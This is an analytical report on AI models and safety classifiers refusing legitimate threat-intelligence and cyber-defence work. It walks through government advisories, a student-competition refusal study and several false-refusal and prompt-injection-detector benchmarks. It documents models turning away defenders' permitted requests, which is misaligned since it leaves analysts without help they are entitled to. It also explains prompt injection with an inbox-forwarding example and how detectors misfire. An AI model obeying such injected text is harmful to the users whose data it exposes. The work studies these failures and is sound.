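# False refusals of threat intelligence text by safety-tuned AI models, and what they imply for pretraining filters

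## What threat intelligence contains and where a model can reject it

Threat intelligence is written analysis of attackers, their methods and their traces. Government agencies, security firms and companies' own security teams produce it to help defenders. A report typically describes how a group got into a network, what it did there, and how others can find it and keep it out. Analysts have begun to give some of this reading to large language models because, according to Deason, Bali and colleagues (2025), there are often more reports than people can read in detail. Their paper, *CyberSOCEval*, presents a set of tests that Meta and the security firm CrowdStrike built for such models.

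Developers add safeguards to stop their models from helping with cyberattacks. A description of an attack shares vocabulary with the attack itself, and often commands too, so these safeguards sometimes block people who are trying to stop one. This error is usually called over-refusal, which means that the model, or a safeguard around it, declines a request that the developer's own policy allows. Developers can also act earlier, with a pretraining filter, which is a rule or classifier that removes text from the training data before the model learns from it. Such a filter could make the same mistake about threat intelligence reports, but the mistake would be much harder to notice because nobody would receive a refusal. How well refusals predict a filter's behavior depends on what the reports contain and on what information is available to each safeguard.

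### Inside a government advisory

*Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (August 2025) is an advisory from a group of government agencies about hackers who broke into the routers of telecommunications companies and other organizations to gather intelligence. It includes many pages of advice on finding intruders and keeping them out, and it also describes the intrusions. The agencies explain that once the intruders were inside a router, they recorded the traffic passing through it to capture network administrators' logins. In at least one case, the router's own configuration file held the key to that login traffic, stored in an encoding that is easy to reverse. Readers of this account learn a plan of attack and why it works, but the account doesn't give them anything they could run.

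The short codes in brackets after many of the sentences are labels from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that attackers have used, with examples and advice on detection. T1040, for instance, stands for network sniffing, and T1070 for removing the traces of an intrusion. An analyst can use the labels to compare one group with another, or to check which techniques the company's monitoring would miss. They give an attacker only a pointer to a public web page.

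The command lines are different. One table in the advisory on Chinese state-sponsored actors lists the commands the intruders typed on a router to record login traffic, save it to a file and send the file away. Anyone who already controls such a router could reuse them after filling in an interface name and a destination. The commands are also ordinary functions of the equipment, and an engineer investigating a login fault might type most of them. A second table shows how the intruders opened a hidden way into the device and gave a new account full rights. The agencies admit that they do not know why the intruders ran the last command in that table, since it only sets a file's permissions to their default.

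A command's wording alone may not show whether it is being used for attack or defense. Some Cisco devices include Guest Shell, a small Linux environment where the intruders worked because few companies monitor it. When they had finished, they removed it with `guestshell disable` and `guestshell destroy`, which the agencies label as covering tracks. Seventeen pages later, the agencies advise administrators to run the same two commands so that intruders have no Guest Shell to use.

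The advisory then lists indicators of compromise, which are traces that defenders can search for in their own records. They include internet addresses that the group used between August 2021 and June 2025, and hashes (fingerprints computed from a file's contents) of the programs it used to move stolen files. The agencies ask readers to check the addresses before blocking them, because some may now belong to someone else. These lists have almost no offensive use, although the group can learn from them which of its servers are known.

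The advisory also contains detection rules, which are patterns for software to match. Two are written in YARA, a format for scanning files. One of these lists seven strings from the attackers' own file-transfer program, including the path of the folder where the developer built it, and flags any program file that contains at least five of them. Another rule, in the Snort format for scanning network traffic, matches attempts to exploit a flaw in Cisco's web interface and create an administrator account. This rule has to spell out parts of the malicious request to match it, so a reader can work out much of the request. That is closer to a working exploit than anything in the narrative, though I would not call it one.

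### What an attacker could reuse

Threat intelligence reports differ widely in how much attack detail they include. *#StopRansomware* (2025, updated August 2026), an advisory on the Medusa ransomware group from the US cybersecurity agency (CISA), the FBI and the health department (HHS), is near the most detailed end. Its appendix lists several pages of commands that the group ran inside victims' networks. Some are complete, including those that delete the backup copies Windows keeps and a sequence that copies a company's password database. Others have placeholders where an address or password would go, and many only retrieve a computer's name or network settings, as any technician might. Outside the appendix, the advisory also includes a complete one-line script that lets an attacker control a web server remotely.

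The agencies say they print all this so that responders can search for the commands and administrators can block them. Most of the commands require an attacker to be inside the network already, and much of the tooling is public. The advisory therefore adds little to what a competent attacker could find, though it saves a less competent one some searching.

*Russian State-Supported Cyber Actors Conduct Phishing Campaign Targeting Users of Zimbra* (2026), by the US National Security Agency (NSA) and 26 other agencies, describes an email that attacked the reader's webmail as soon as the reader opened it. The agencies list the twelve stages of the malicious script in order and explain how it collected 90 days of mail, but they abbreviate the script itself. An attacker would still have to write the code, though a skilled programmer could use the description as a specification. Whether a text only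 describes an attack is therefore a matter of degree and depends partly on who is reading.

### The everyday tasks

Analysts repeatedly perform a few tasks on threat intelligence text, and these tasks differ in how much attack material the model takes in and how much it produces.

- **Summarizing a report.** The whole report goes in, commands included, and a few paragraphs for a manager or a colleague come out.
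- **Mapping it to ATT&CK.** The model matches each described action to a technique label. Deason and colleagues test this with reports from CrowdStrike and US agencies.
- **Extracting indicators.** The output is a list of addresses, hashes and file names. Agencies often supply one in machine-readable form, but analysts have to pull it out of many other reports themselves.
- **Writing a detection rule.** The output has to contain pieces of the attack, since the rule cannot match what it does not specify.
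- **Explaining a malware sample.** The analyst supplies code, or a log of what the program did in an isolated test machine, and asks how it works.

The last of these comes closest to what an attacker might ask for. *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (CISA, NSA and Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, 2025) describes a program that Chinese state-sponsored hackers used to keep access to victims' servers. The program checks where it is running, copies itself under a plausible file name, reinstalls itself after a disruption and hides its messages in layers of encryption. Defenders need the report's account of how it does this to find the program and remove all of it. Without the hashes and heading, parts of that account would read much like design notes for a backdoor.

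### Three points of rejection

Suppose an analyst pastes the Medusa appendix into a chat and asks for a detection rule. Refusal training, which follows pretraining and teaches the model itself to decline some requests, takes effect as the model writes its answer. The model can use the whole conversation, including the appendix, the request, and anything the analyst has said about the job, though it cannot check what the analyst says. If it declines, the analyst knows at once and can rephrase, explain, or try another model, but a vague or incomplete answer is harder to spot.

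A safety classifier is a separate model that reads the request, the answer, or both, and blocks or reroutes whatever looks harmful. It can act before the main model starts or interrupt its answer partway. Some developers send flagged requests to a less capable fallback model instead of refusing them. The analyst can try again here too. The developer can adjust the classifier's threshold, or exempt a customer, without retraining the main model.

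A pretraining filter would process the same appendix as one of a great many documents, before any analyst asked about it. It would have the text and perhaps the web address, but no request or stated purpose. If it removes the appendix by mistake, no one gets an error message. The developer can restore the document for the next training run if someone notices the mistake and the developer kept a copy, but the finished model will already have been trained without it. An analyst can still paste that one report into a conversation, but the model would still lack the background it would have learned from thousands of others.

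### Counting the errors

The same arithmetic serves for all of these safeguards. Take an invented filter that judges 1,000 documents, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Harmful | Benign | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Passed | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that a filter catches, so a filter that catches 80 of 100 has a recall of 80%. The false positive rate is the share of benign items that it flags, which is 10% if it flags 90 of 900. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, which for this filter is 80 of 170, or about 47%. When the items are requests and the flag is a refusal, the false positive rate is called the false refusal rate.

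People often confuse the false positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong, which is 53% in this example. The gap between the two widens as harmful text becomes rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000 documents were harmful, and recall and the false positive rate stayed the same, the filter would flag 8 harmful documents and 99 benign ones, so about 93% of its flags would be wrong.

Some of these errors are deliberate. A developer may set a safety margin, which means the system blocks some requests that are probably benign in order to miss fewer harmful ones. The benign requests it blocks still count as false positives, even though the system is working as intended.

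### What counts as harmful

Every number in the table depends on how someone sorted the documents into harmful and benign beforehand. Suppose that 60 of the 90 benign documents that the filter flagged are threat reports with working commands in them, and that a second reviewer counts any text with working commands as harmful. If none of the documents that passed would change category, the false positive rate drops from 10% to under 4% and precision rises from 47% to 82%, even though the filter's decisions are the same.

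Two reviewers could defend opposite decisions about whether a filter should remove the Medusa advisory. The agencies that published it marked it TLP:CLEAR, which allows unlimited sharing and which publishers may use when information carries "minimal or no foreseeable risk of misuse". By that judgment, removing the advisory is an error. A model developer might answer that the agencies were thinking of people reading one document, whereas a model can combine thousands of them and walk a novice through the result. That worry is reasonable, but it concerns what a model could do with the whole literature and does not show that any particular report is dangerous.

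Sometimes the text alone does not show whether the use of a tool is malicious. FBI, CISA, DC3, NSA, USSS and KNPA's *#StopRansomware* (2026), an advisory on the Gunra ransomware by US agencies and the South Korean police, lists fourteen tools that the group used. They include Mimikatz, which extracts passwords from Windows, but also the file archiver 7-Zip and the office chat program Slack. The agencies caution against treating the use of any of these tools as malicious without evidence that ties it to an attacker. A model talking with an analyst may have a little evidence of that kind. A pretraining filter has none about the people who will later use the model, so the filter's developer has to define harm by what a document contains, where it came from, or what its author evidently wrote it for.

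## Refusals at a student cyber defense competition

At the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, teams of US students defend live computer systems while professional hackers attack them with the organizers' permission. There is little doubt about the students' purpose, so the competition is a good place to look for over-refusal. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analyzed 2,390 conversations from the competition, each with one request and one answer. The researchers work at Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations to AI developers. An earlier benchmark, CyberSecEval 2, measured false refusals on requests its developers made up, whereas these requests came from students defending live systems.

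Three models answered the students: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Llama is open-weight, meaning Meta publishes its parameters and anyone with the hardware can run it. All three date from 2024, so their refusal rates may not apply to later models.

### Counting the refusals

A program searched each answer for phrases such as "I can't help", "against my guidelines" or "could be misused for", and counted any answer with at least one match as a refusal. By this count, the models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. The researchers describe three kinds of refusal: flat refusals, refusals with an explanation or a referral to a professional, and "degraded" answers that give only generic advice. The 12.2% includes all three.

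The lead author describes the same figure differently in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, a post on the company's site. Campbell (2026) calls the 12.2% "outright refusal" and counts degraded answers in addition to it. The paper is the better source because it sets out the method, but none of the phrases it lists would obviously catch a vague answer, so the number of degraded answers in the total is unknown.

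Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. The researchers present this as a threefold difference "in identical defensive contexts". However, the totals add up only if one model answered in each conversation, so the three may have received different requests, and the paper does not explain which students used which model. The researchers also did not send the models any requests from attackers, so the figures cannot show whether Claude's extra refusals provided any extra protection.

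How much the refusals harmed the students is also unknown. Correlating each team's refusal rate with its competition score would have been a useful test, and the researchers list it among their methods, but they report no result.

### Eleven words

The program marked a request as having attack vocabulary if it contained any of eleven words: exploit, payload, shell, bypass, crack, brute, dump, pivot, c2, obfuscate or evasion. The program ignored the "shell" in PowerShell, a standard Windows tool. The models refused 30.5% of requests with such a word and 11.2% of the rest, a ratio of 2.72. Campbell and colleagues call this vocabulary the dominant predictor of refusal.

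The published rates are enough to check that. The refusal rate was 30.5% for requests with an attack word, 11.2% for those without one, and 12.2% overall, so requests with an attack word can make up only about 5% of the total, or roughly 120 requests. The same reasoning gives approximate numbers for the authorization results below. Only the totals in the first row come from the researchers; the other counts are estimates that best fit their percentages.

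| Requests | Share refused | Approximate count |
|---|---:|---:|
| All | 12.2% | 291 of 2,390 |
| With an attack word | 30.5% | 36 of 118 |
| Without an attack word | 11.2% | 255 of 2,272 |
| With an authorization signal | 21.8% | 27 of 124 |
| Without an authorization signal | 11.6% | 264 of 2,266 |
| With both | 50.0% | 5 of 10 |
| With an attack word only | 28.7% | 31 of 108 |

About seven in eight refusals followed requests that contained none of the eleven words. Even at the ordinary rate of 11.2%, the models would have refused about 13 of the 118 requests that did contain one. The words could explain at most the remaining 23 or so refusals, which are 8% of the total.

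The attack words may not have caused the refusals. In their abstract, the researchers compare requests containing these words with "semantically equivalent neutral requests", but the neutral requests are all the others that students sent. A student who writes "payload" is probably asking for something different from a student who wants to restart a mail server, and a model may react to the task rather than the word. Rewriting the same requests without the words and sending them again would separate the two explanations. The researchers announce this experiment in an appendix, but the test they print there is of authorization claims, with an instruction to leave any offensive terminology in place.

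### Predicting a refusal

Another analysis in the paper provides evidence against individual words as the cause of the refusals. The researchers trained classifiers to predict whether a model had refused a request, giving each classifier a different kind of information. They scored the predictions by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen refused request above a randomly chosen answered one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

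| What the classifier could use | AUC |
|---|---:|
| Embedding and all annotations | 0.842 |
| Embedding only | 0.827 |
| All annotations | 0.669 |
| Which model answered | 0.623 |
| Attack words and authorization signals | 0.572 |
| Task category | 0.569 |

Embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings, predicted refusals far better than the keywords did. Refused requests also tended to have similar embeddings. On average, the models had refused 32.7% of the ten requests closest to a refused one, compared with 12.3% of the ten closest to an answered one.

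Something in the requests beyond the eleven words is therefore associated with refusal. Campbell and colleagues infer that the models refuse whatever is close in meaning to harmful content. This is plausible, but an embedding also reflects the topic, the phrasing and whether the student wants a script or an explanation. They did not measure how close the requests were to harmful ones, and they acknowledge that what the boundary represents is an open question. If students sent near-duplicate requests, those would also improve the classifier's results.

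Keywords also scored low because only about one request in twenty contained an attack word, so the words could not help rank the rest. At the refusal rates in the earlier table, a classifier that ranked every request with an attack word above all the others would score only about 0.54. Attack words could therefore matter a good deal in the requests that contain them and still predict very little across all requests.

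The paper concludes that "offensive vocabulary, not intent" drives refusals, and Campbell blames surface-level word cues in the post, but the paper's own prediction test shows that the words predict most refusals poorly. The researchers also report that every request came from a defender, so intent never varied, and the data cannot show whether the models would have responded to it.

### Claims of authorization

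The models refused students more often when they mentioned the competition, though one would expect this to help. They refused 21.8% of requests with an authorization signal and 11.6% of those without. Campbell and colleagues offer two possible reasons. A justification may mark the request as sensitive, or the model may have learned that attackers often pretend to have permission. In a follow-up, the researchers had the requests rewritten without the signals, and the refusal rate fell to 13.7%, which fits a drop from 27 refusals to 17 among 124 requests.

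The first weakness is that the program counted some ambiguous terms as signals of authorization. It looked for "blue team" (the usual name for defenders in an exercise), "NCCDC" and "authorized", but also for "our network", "competition" and "defender". Microsoft Defender is the antivirus program built into Windows, so a student who asked how to switch it off would count as claiming authorization. A model might well refuse that request for a reason unrelated to any such claim. The researchers do not report how often this happened.

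The rewriting experiment avoids part of this problem because it compares two versions of the same request, but it lacks a control. Models do not always give the same answer twice, and the researchers describe rewriting the requests that the models had refused. If they did not retest the requests that the models had answered, the refusal rate could only stay the same or fall. As a control, they needed to resend the refused requests unchanged and count how many succeeded.

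*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) repeated refused requests to six newer models, using general test prompts. It left out the harmful prompts and asked each of the rest four more times. Depending on the model, between 2% and 15% drew a mixture of refusals and answers, or 22% to 35% under the loosest counting rule. In the students' case, 10 of 27 refusals (37%) disappeared, so chance probably does not explain the entire drop, but with so few requests and such different models, it could explain a good part of it.

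The researchers print only one rewritten request, and it raises further doubts. A student wanted a "sprayer", a program that tries default passwords on every web application in a network, for "a cybersecurity competition try-out". Llama refused. In the rewritten version, the same program was for "a cybersecurity challenge", and Llama outlined how to build it. Both versions mention a contest, so the rewrite changed the context without really removing it. A sprayer is also an attack tool. Trainers need such tools, but a developer might reasonably have the model refuse this request out of caution, so the refusal is not a clear case of turning away a defender.

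Requests with both an attack word and an authorization signal had the highest refusal rate in the paper, 50.0%. The researchers conclude from this that authorization amplifies perceived risk. But the rate is consistent with just 5 refusals in 10 requests, and chance alone could easily explain the gap between that and the 31 refusals in 108 requests without a signal.

Other details of a request can also prompt a refusal. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) found that eight newer models refused between 3% and 100% of security tests on harmless dummy sites. Two of the models that refused every test objected that the address belonged to a real website.

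*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond when the system, not just the user, indicates that a request is authorized. Ten newer models worked as office assistants, and labels from the surrounding software showed who had written a document and what the user was permitted to do. The models still failed 37% of authorized requests on average, and the figure stayed between 37% and 39% whatever information they had. Some of those failures were technical, such as running out of turns. When a model gave a reason, it was most often that the material was sensitive. The tasks did not involve security, but the results suggest that reliable proof of permission would not by itself stop a model from refusing.

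### Checking the phrase search against human readers

Three of the researchers read 200 of the answers and labeled each as a refusal or not. They agreed fairly well and settled disagreements by majority vote. The phrase search matched their verdict on 80% of the answers. It flagged half of the sample, while the readers labeled only 35% as refusals. These figures imply that the search flagged about 35 answers that the readers did not consider refusals and missed about 5 that they did.

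| | Readers: refusal | Readers: not a refusal | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Phrase found | 65 | 35 | 100 |
| No phrase found | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Total | 70 | 130 | 200 |

More than a third of the flagged answers in the sample were not refusals. This does not show that the reported rates are "conservative upper bounds", as Campbell and colleagues conclude. They describe the sample as random, but a random sample would have included about 24 flagged answers, and theirs had 100. They probably drew half of the sample from flagged answers and half from the others. That is a sensible way to check a classifier, but the errors in each half must then be weighted differently to estimate the overall refusal rate.

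If the sample's rates held for the full set, 65% of the 291 flagged answers, or about 189, would be real refusals. The program would also have missed refusals in 5% of the 2,099 unflagged answers, or about 105. The total of 294 is almost exactly the published number, though it would include many different conversations. The estimate is loose because it depends heavily on five missed refusals in the sample. A true refusal rate anywhere from about 9% to 18% would be compatible with it.

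The errors affect the comparisons more than the total. If they fell evenly on all requests, the refusal rate would drop to about 23% for requests with attack words and rise slightly to 12% for those without, and the ratio would shrink from 2.72 to about 2.

The errors may not have been spread evenly across topics. The program also counted "potentially malicious" and "could be used for" as signs of refusal, so it would record a full and helpful explanation of a suspicious script as a refusal if the explanation contained either phrase. This would inflate the refusal rate for malware questions in particular, but the size of the effect cannot be determined without a breakdown of the 35 false alarms.

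Phrase searches can be more accurate than this. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), a similar search agreed with human readers on 90% of answers to another set of prompts, excluding answers on which the readers disagreed. Whether a search overcounts or undercounts refusals also depends on the model. Jordan compared a phrase search with two judge models. The search counted 32.8% of answers from OpenAI's GPT-5 mini as refusals, compared with 20.9% for the judges, because that model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the search counted 7.0%, compared with 11.5% for the judges, because that model words its refusals more conversationally. Differences in style could likewise explain some of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other two models at the competition.

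### Which requests resemble reading a report

Refusal rates varied more by task than by any other factor the researchers recorded. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening, which means fixing unsafe settings before an attacker finds them. The refusal rate was 34.3% for malware analysis, 22.7% for vulnerability assessment, 18.9% for incident response and zero for log analysis.

The program also used keywords to assign each request to a category. It checked eight lists in a fixed order and took the first match, so any request that mentioned a virus counted as malware analysis, even if the student only wanted to delete it. "Exploit" is both an attack word and a sign of vulnerability assessment, so the results by task and by vocabulary partly repeat each other. The paper does not give the number of requests in each category. A rate of 43.8% could therefore mean 7 refusals in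 16 requests or 70 in 160, and the rate would be much less certain with only 16 requests.

Malware analysis is the closest match to an analyst's work on threat intelligence, and its refusal rate of 34.3% is concerning, though probably inflated. Log analysis resembles the search for indicators of compromise, and the models refused no requests in that category. Incident response includes questions about what a strange entry on a server means, which are much like the questions a reader of an advisory would ask, but also requests for help removing an intruder, which are not. The vulnerability category is similarly mixed, since it includes both questions about how a published flaw works and requests for help scanning a network for flaws.

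Students doing system hardening, credential management, firewall configuration or network scanning want to change or probe a machine, which is less like reading. None of the eight categories covers summarizing a report, matching it to ATT&CK techniques or writing a detection rule, and the paper has no results for students who paste in a whole advisory. Its refusal rates are therefore not a direct estimate of the errors of a pretraining filter, which judges whole documents.

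Campbell and colleagues explain the high refusal rates by the need to discuss attacks. This explanation fits malware analysis but fits hardening poorly, because hardening had the highest refusal rate even though it gives students less need to describe an attack.

The type of output students asked for may be a better explanation. Jordan took 265 requests for something usable, such as instructions, code or text to send, that models had refused on some attempts and answered on others, and rewrote them as requests for an explanation of the same topic. Models never refused 263 of the rewritten requests. The prompts were general and borderline, so the result may not apply to security work or to firmer refusals. If it does, an analyst who wants a report explained should have less trouble than one who wants a detection rule or a script. It would also fit the hardening result if many of those students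 asked for scripts, but the published data do not show that they did.

Urgency may also affect refusals. Campbell writes that models seemed somewhat more willing to help when students described an attack in progress, but gives no figures. Models refused 18.9% of incident response requests, well above the average, although that category also includes investigations after an attack.

### What is known about newer models

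None of the newer measurements repeats the competition's requests, so they don't establish whether refusal rates have changed since 2024. They do show that models still refuse legitimate requests, and that newer models don't always do so less often. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that on security-related tasks in its programming tool Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused legitimate ones more often.

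In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards "can also block legitimate defensive work". It also reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of them, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained for approved security researchers, completed 95.0%. Removing the separate safeguards around GPT-5.6 Sol raised its completion rate only to 2.0%, so nearly all of the resistance to these requests came from the model itself. Very few people reading a threat report would make such requests.

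Many of Claude Opus 5's refusals, by contrast, come from a safety classifier. When Jordan sent the model 7,664 general test prompts, a classifier blocked 794 and the model itself declined 790. For the other five models given the same prompts, classifier blocks ranged from none for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini to 146 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A phrase search of the model's answers, like the one used on the students' conversations, could miss Opus 5's 794 blocks because the model may never have written an answer.

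## Benchmarks of false refusal and of guard models that over-trigger

The students at the competition wrote their own requests, so the models may have received different ones. A benchmark is less realistic but more controlled. Its developers collect items they consider harmless, send the same items to every model and count the refusals. The result depends heavily on which items they chose, and few have chosen anything like a threat report.

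### Meta's false refusal rate

Meta's first CyberSecEval, from December 2023, tested models with requests for help with cyberattacks in ten categories based on ATT&CK. Models scored better the less they helped, so one that refused everything would have had a perfect score. *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) added a set of "borderline" prompts to detect excessive refusal. These are benign requests about security, including defense, that may look malicious to a model. The paper gives port scanning as an example of the ambiguity, since administrators and intruders both do it.

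They then plotted each model's false refusal rate against its resistance to the attack requests. Several models kept false refusals below 15%, but Meta's own CodeLlama 70B refused 70% of the borderline prompts. Its results on the attack requests did not reveal this problem. The researchers noted approvingly that the model had come close to other leading models on those requests, while the rest of the CodeLlama family still complied more often.

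Bhatt and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between safety and helpfulness is small for many models, but Meta's scoring method makes this less certain. According to Meta's documentation for the test, *MITRE and FRR Benchmarks*, Meta uses a keyword search to detect refusals of borderline prompts and a second model to judge whether answers to attack requests would help an attacker. A vague answer scores well on both measures because it contains no refusal phrase and doesn't help anyone. A model that gave only generic advice could therefore appear to distinguish perfectly between borderline prompts and attack requests.

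The attack requests may also have been too easy to recognize. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) tested three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 100 of Meta's requests and on subtler requests of its own. The models complied with about 90% of the subtler requests but with fewer of Meta's, which the paper calls "too obviously malicious". A model that can tell blatant attack requests from harmless questions may still be unable to tell a threat report from an attacker's notes.

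*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of thirteen sets of malicious-code prompts, credits CyberSecEval 2 with formalizing the trade-off that later sets measure. Meta also used CyberSecEval 2's borderline prompts to test its safety classifier, Llama Guard 3. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) found that the classifier caused false refusals on 2% of these prompts when it checked only the model's answers, and on 10% when it checked the prompts as well. Checking both cut compliance with attack requests roughly in half. The paper gives no corresponding figure for checking answers alone, so it is unclear how much protection checking the prompts added. It caused more false refusals because the prompts were written to look suspicious, whereas the answers show what the user actually wanted.

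### Results for models of 2025 and 2026

Meta kept the false refusal test in CyberSecEval 4, but public results for recent models are scarce. Inspect Evals' *CyberSecEval 4*, which adapts the tests for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, has April 2026 results for five models. To save money, those runs used only 17 of the 750 borderline prompts. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5 mini refused none, while GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused one each (5.9%).

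That sample is too small to show progress since 2024. A model that would refuse 16% of the full set has about a one in twenty chance of refusing none of 17 prompts. The developers say the run mainly checks that their adaptation works.

A much larger test, *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, November 2026), gave ten models 430 pieces of vulnerable software and made three requests about each: find and explain a flaw in the code, write a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that a flaw is real), and write a working exploit. Three security experts rated each proof of concept on a four-level scale by how much work it would leave for an attacker. The researchers count all 430 explanations and the 157 proofs of concept in the two lower-risk levels as safe.

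Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused all 157 low-risk proofs of concept. They differed in how often they refused the 430 explanations. GPT-6 Astra refused only 5, while the published percentages imply that GPT-5.6 Sol refused about 104 and Claude Opus 5.5 about 209, or nearly half. The three open-weight models rarely refused anything, even requests for exploits.

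The provider's filters caused 99.5% of the closed models' refusals, either by blocking the request or by sending it to a fallback model. These filters were not reliably stricter with riskier requests. Claude Opus 4.8's refusal rate was 93% for the low-risk proofs of concept but only 76% for the high-risk ones.

Saebo and colleagues also tested whether stating a purpose helps. They took 50 of the vulnerabilities and told five models that the work was for a course, a company's security team, a client's penetration test or a benchmark. Three models hardly changed. GPT-5.6 Terra became more willing to help with risky requests, while Claude Opus 5.5's compliance with safe requests fell from 53% to between 37% and 51%, depending on the purpose. Something similar happened to students who mentioned the competition, but this test compared the same tasks with and without the claim. However, the researchers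 ran each request only once, and the largest drop was about 12 requests out of 73, so some of it could be chance.

These tasks all differ somewhat from an analyst's reading. In this test, the model had to find a flaw in source code without any description before it could explain it, and an attacker would start the same way. Summarizing a published advisory requires much less of the model, so I expect fewer refusals there.

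### Questions about reports and malware logs

*CyberSOCEval*, by Deason and colleagues, comes much closer. In its threat intelligence half, models answer 588 multiple-choice questions about 45 reports from CrowdStrike, CISA, the NSA and the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. They receive each report as page images and must pick all the correct options and no others. One question might be how a group's use of one vulnerability affects a particular industry.

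The malware half has 609 questions that require the model to interpret logs. CrowdStrike made the logs by running ransomware, password stealers and other malicious programs on an isolated test machine, which recorded the processes they started, the files they wrote and the addresses they contacted.

Models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek got 43% to 53% of the report questions and 15% to 28% of the malware questions entirely right. Random guessing would have scored below 5% on either set.

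Deason and colleagues report the number of "parsable responses", meaning answers that their program could read, but not the number of refusals. A refusal would presumably count as unparsable, but so would an answer in the wrong format. When a large share of a model's answers failed this check at first, the researchers adjusted its instructions to encourage the right format. If some of those failures were refusals, the adjustment could have removed them without anyone recording it.

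The missing refusal count is weak evidence that models seldom refuse to read reports. The researchers looked at the failed answers closely enough to change the instructions, and they describe the failures as formatting problems. Four of the researchers had also worked on *CyberSecEval 2*, so they knew about false refusals. If models had regularly declined to read a CISA advisory, they would probably have mentioned it.

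Scores from the Inspect Evals rerun give a rough upper limit on the number of refusals. Answers are scored from 0 to 1, with partial credit for overlap with the correct answer, and a refusal should score 0. On 13 questions about threat reports, the five models averaged between 0.72 and 0.81, so none could have refused more than 3, even if all its other answers were perfect. On 14 malware questions the averages were lower, which allows up to 6 refusals. The real numbers could well be zero, since models also lose points for ordinary mistakes.

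The test's format makes refusals less likely. A model that replies with a few letters writes nothing an attacker could use, so a classifier that checks answers has nothing to flag. A classifier that reads only text also could not have read the page images. The researchers also supplied the reports as text, and scores rose by 5 to 10 percentage points. The rise is reassuring, though refusals would not lower a score calculated only from parsable answers. The test therefore gives some reason to think that models will read a report, but no evidence that they will write a detection rule from it.

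Other threat intelligence benchmarks could also provide refusal counts if someone checked the models' answers. CTIBench tests models on factual questions about threats, rating vulnerabilities, and attributing attacks to groups. Stanford AIMS Lab publishes individual answers to CTIBench questions, which would make such a count possible. On one question, five older models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, all chose the same wrong letter and none refused, though a single quiz question is a weak test of refusal.

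### Why a quoted attack can trip a detector

Some guard models screen for prompt injection, which is text in a document written as instructions to the model that processes it. For example, an email might contain a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox. Companies run these detectors on material before an AI agent processes it, and discard anything flagged. An agent that collects threat reports for an analyst might have to pass each report through such a detector.

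A report on an injection attack is most useful if it quotes the injected text, so that defenders can search for it. A detector then finds the same words in the report as in the attack. Only the surrounding sentences show that the author is quoting, and a small classifier may give them too little weight. Many detectors also split long documents into pieces, which can separate the quotation from the sentence that introduces it.

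Flagging a report that quotes a prompt injection may be correct by the detector's own definition. Meta's Prompt Guard has a label for documents that contain embedded instructions. The quoted injection is such an instruction, and a model could conceivably obey it. Wan and colleagues found that Prompt Guard caught 71.4% of injections at a false positive rate of 1%, but their benign examples were similar texts with the injection removed. The 1% therefore does not measure how often the detector flags a harmless quotation.

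Commands and exploit code can resemble instructions to a language model even though they aren't. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that a combination of defenses flagged 5.7% of harmless retrieved texts. Most of the errors involved language that reads like instructions, such as technical documentation describing system commands. The appendix to the Medusa advisory consists of several pages of such documentation.

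### NotInject and the detectors that came after

In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) built NotInject, a test of this weakness. They compared how often words occur in known injections and in ordinary requests, and kept the words typical of injections, such as "ignore". A language model and three people with security expertise removed unsuitable words. GPT-4o mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences, a third with one of the remaining words, a third with two and a third with three. One is a question about whether it is safe to ignore a warning in the user's code.

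The researchers report accuracy, but since every sentence is benign, each error is a false positive. The table therefore shows the share of these sentences that each system wrongly flagged, next to the share of ordinary benign text it flagged and the share of attacks it caught.

| System | Ordinary benign text flagged | NotInject sentences flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prompt Guard | 73.2% | 99.1% | 97.1% |
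| Deepset | 65.9% | 94.7% | 91.5% |
| Fmops | 65.4% | 94.4% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 43.4% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o | 9.2% | 13.3% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard | 14.3% | 12.7% | 77.4% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 12.4% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 0.3% | 28.3% |

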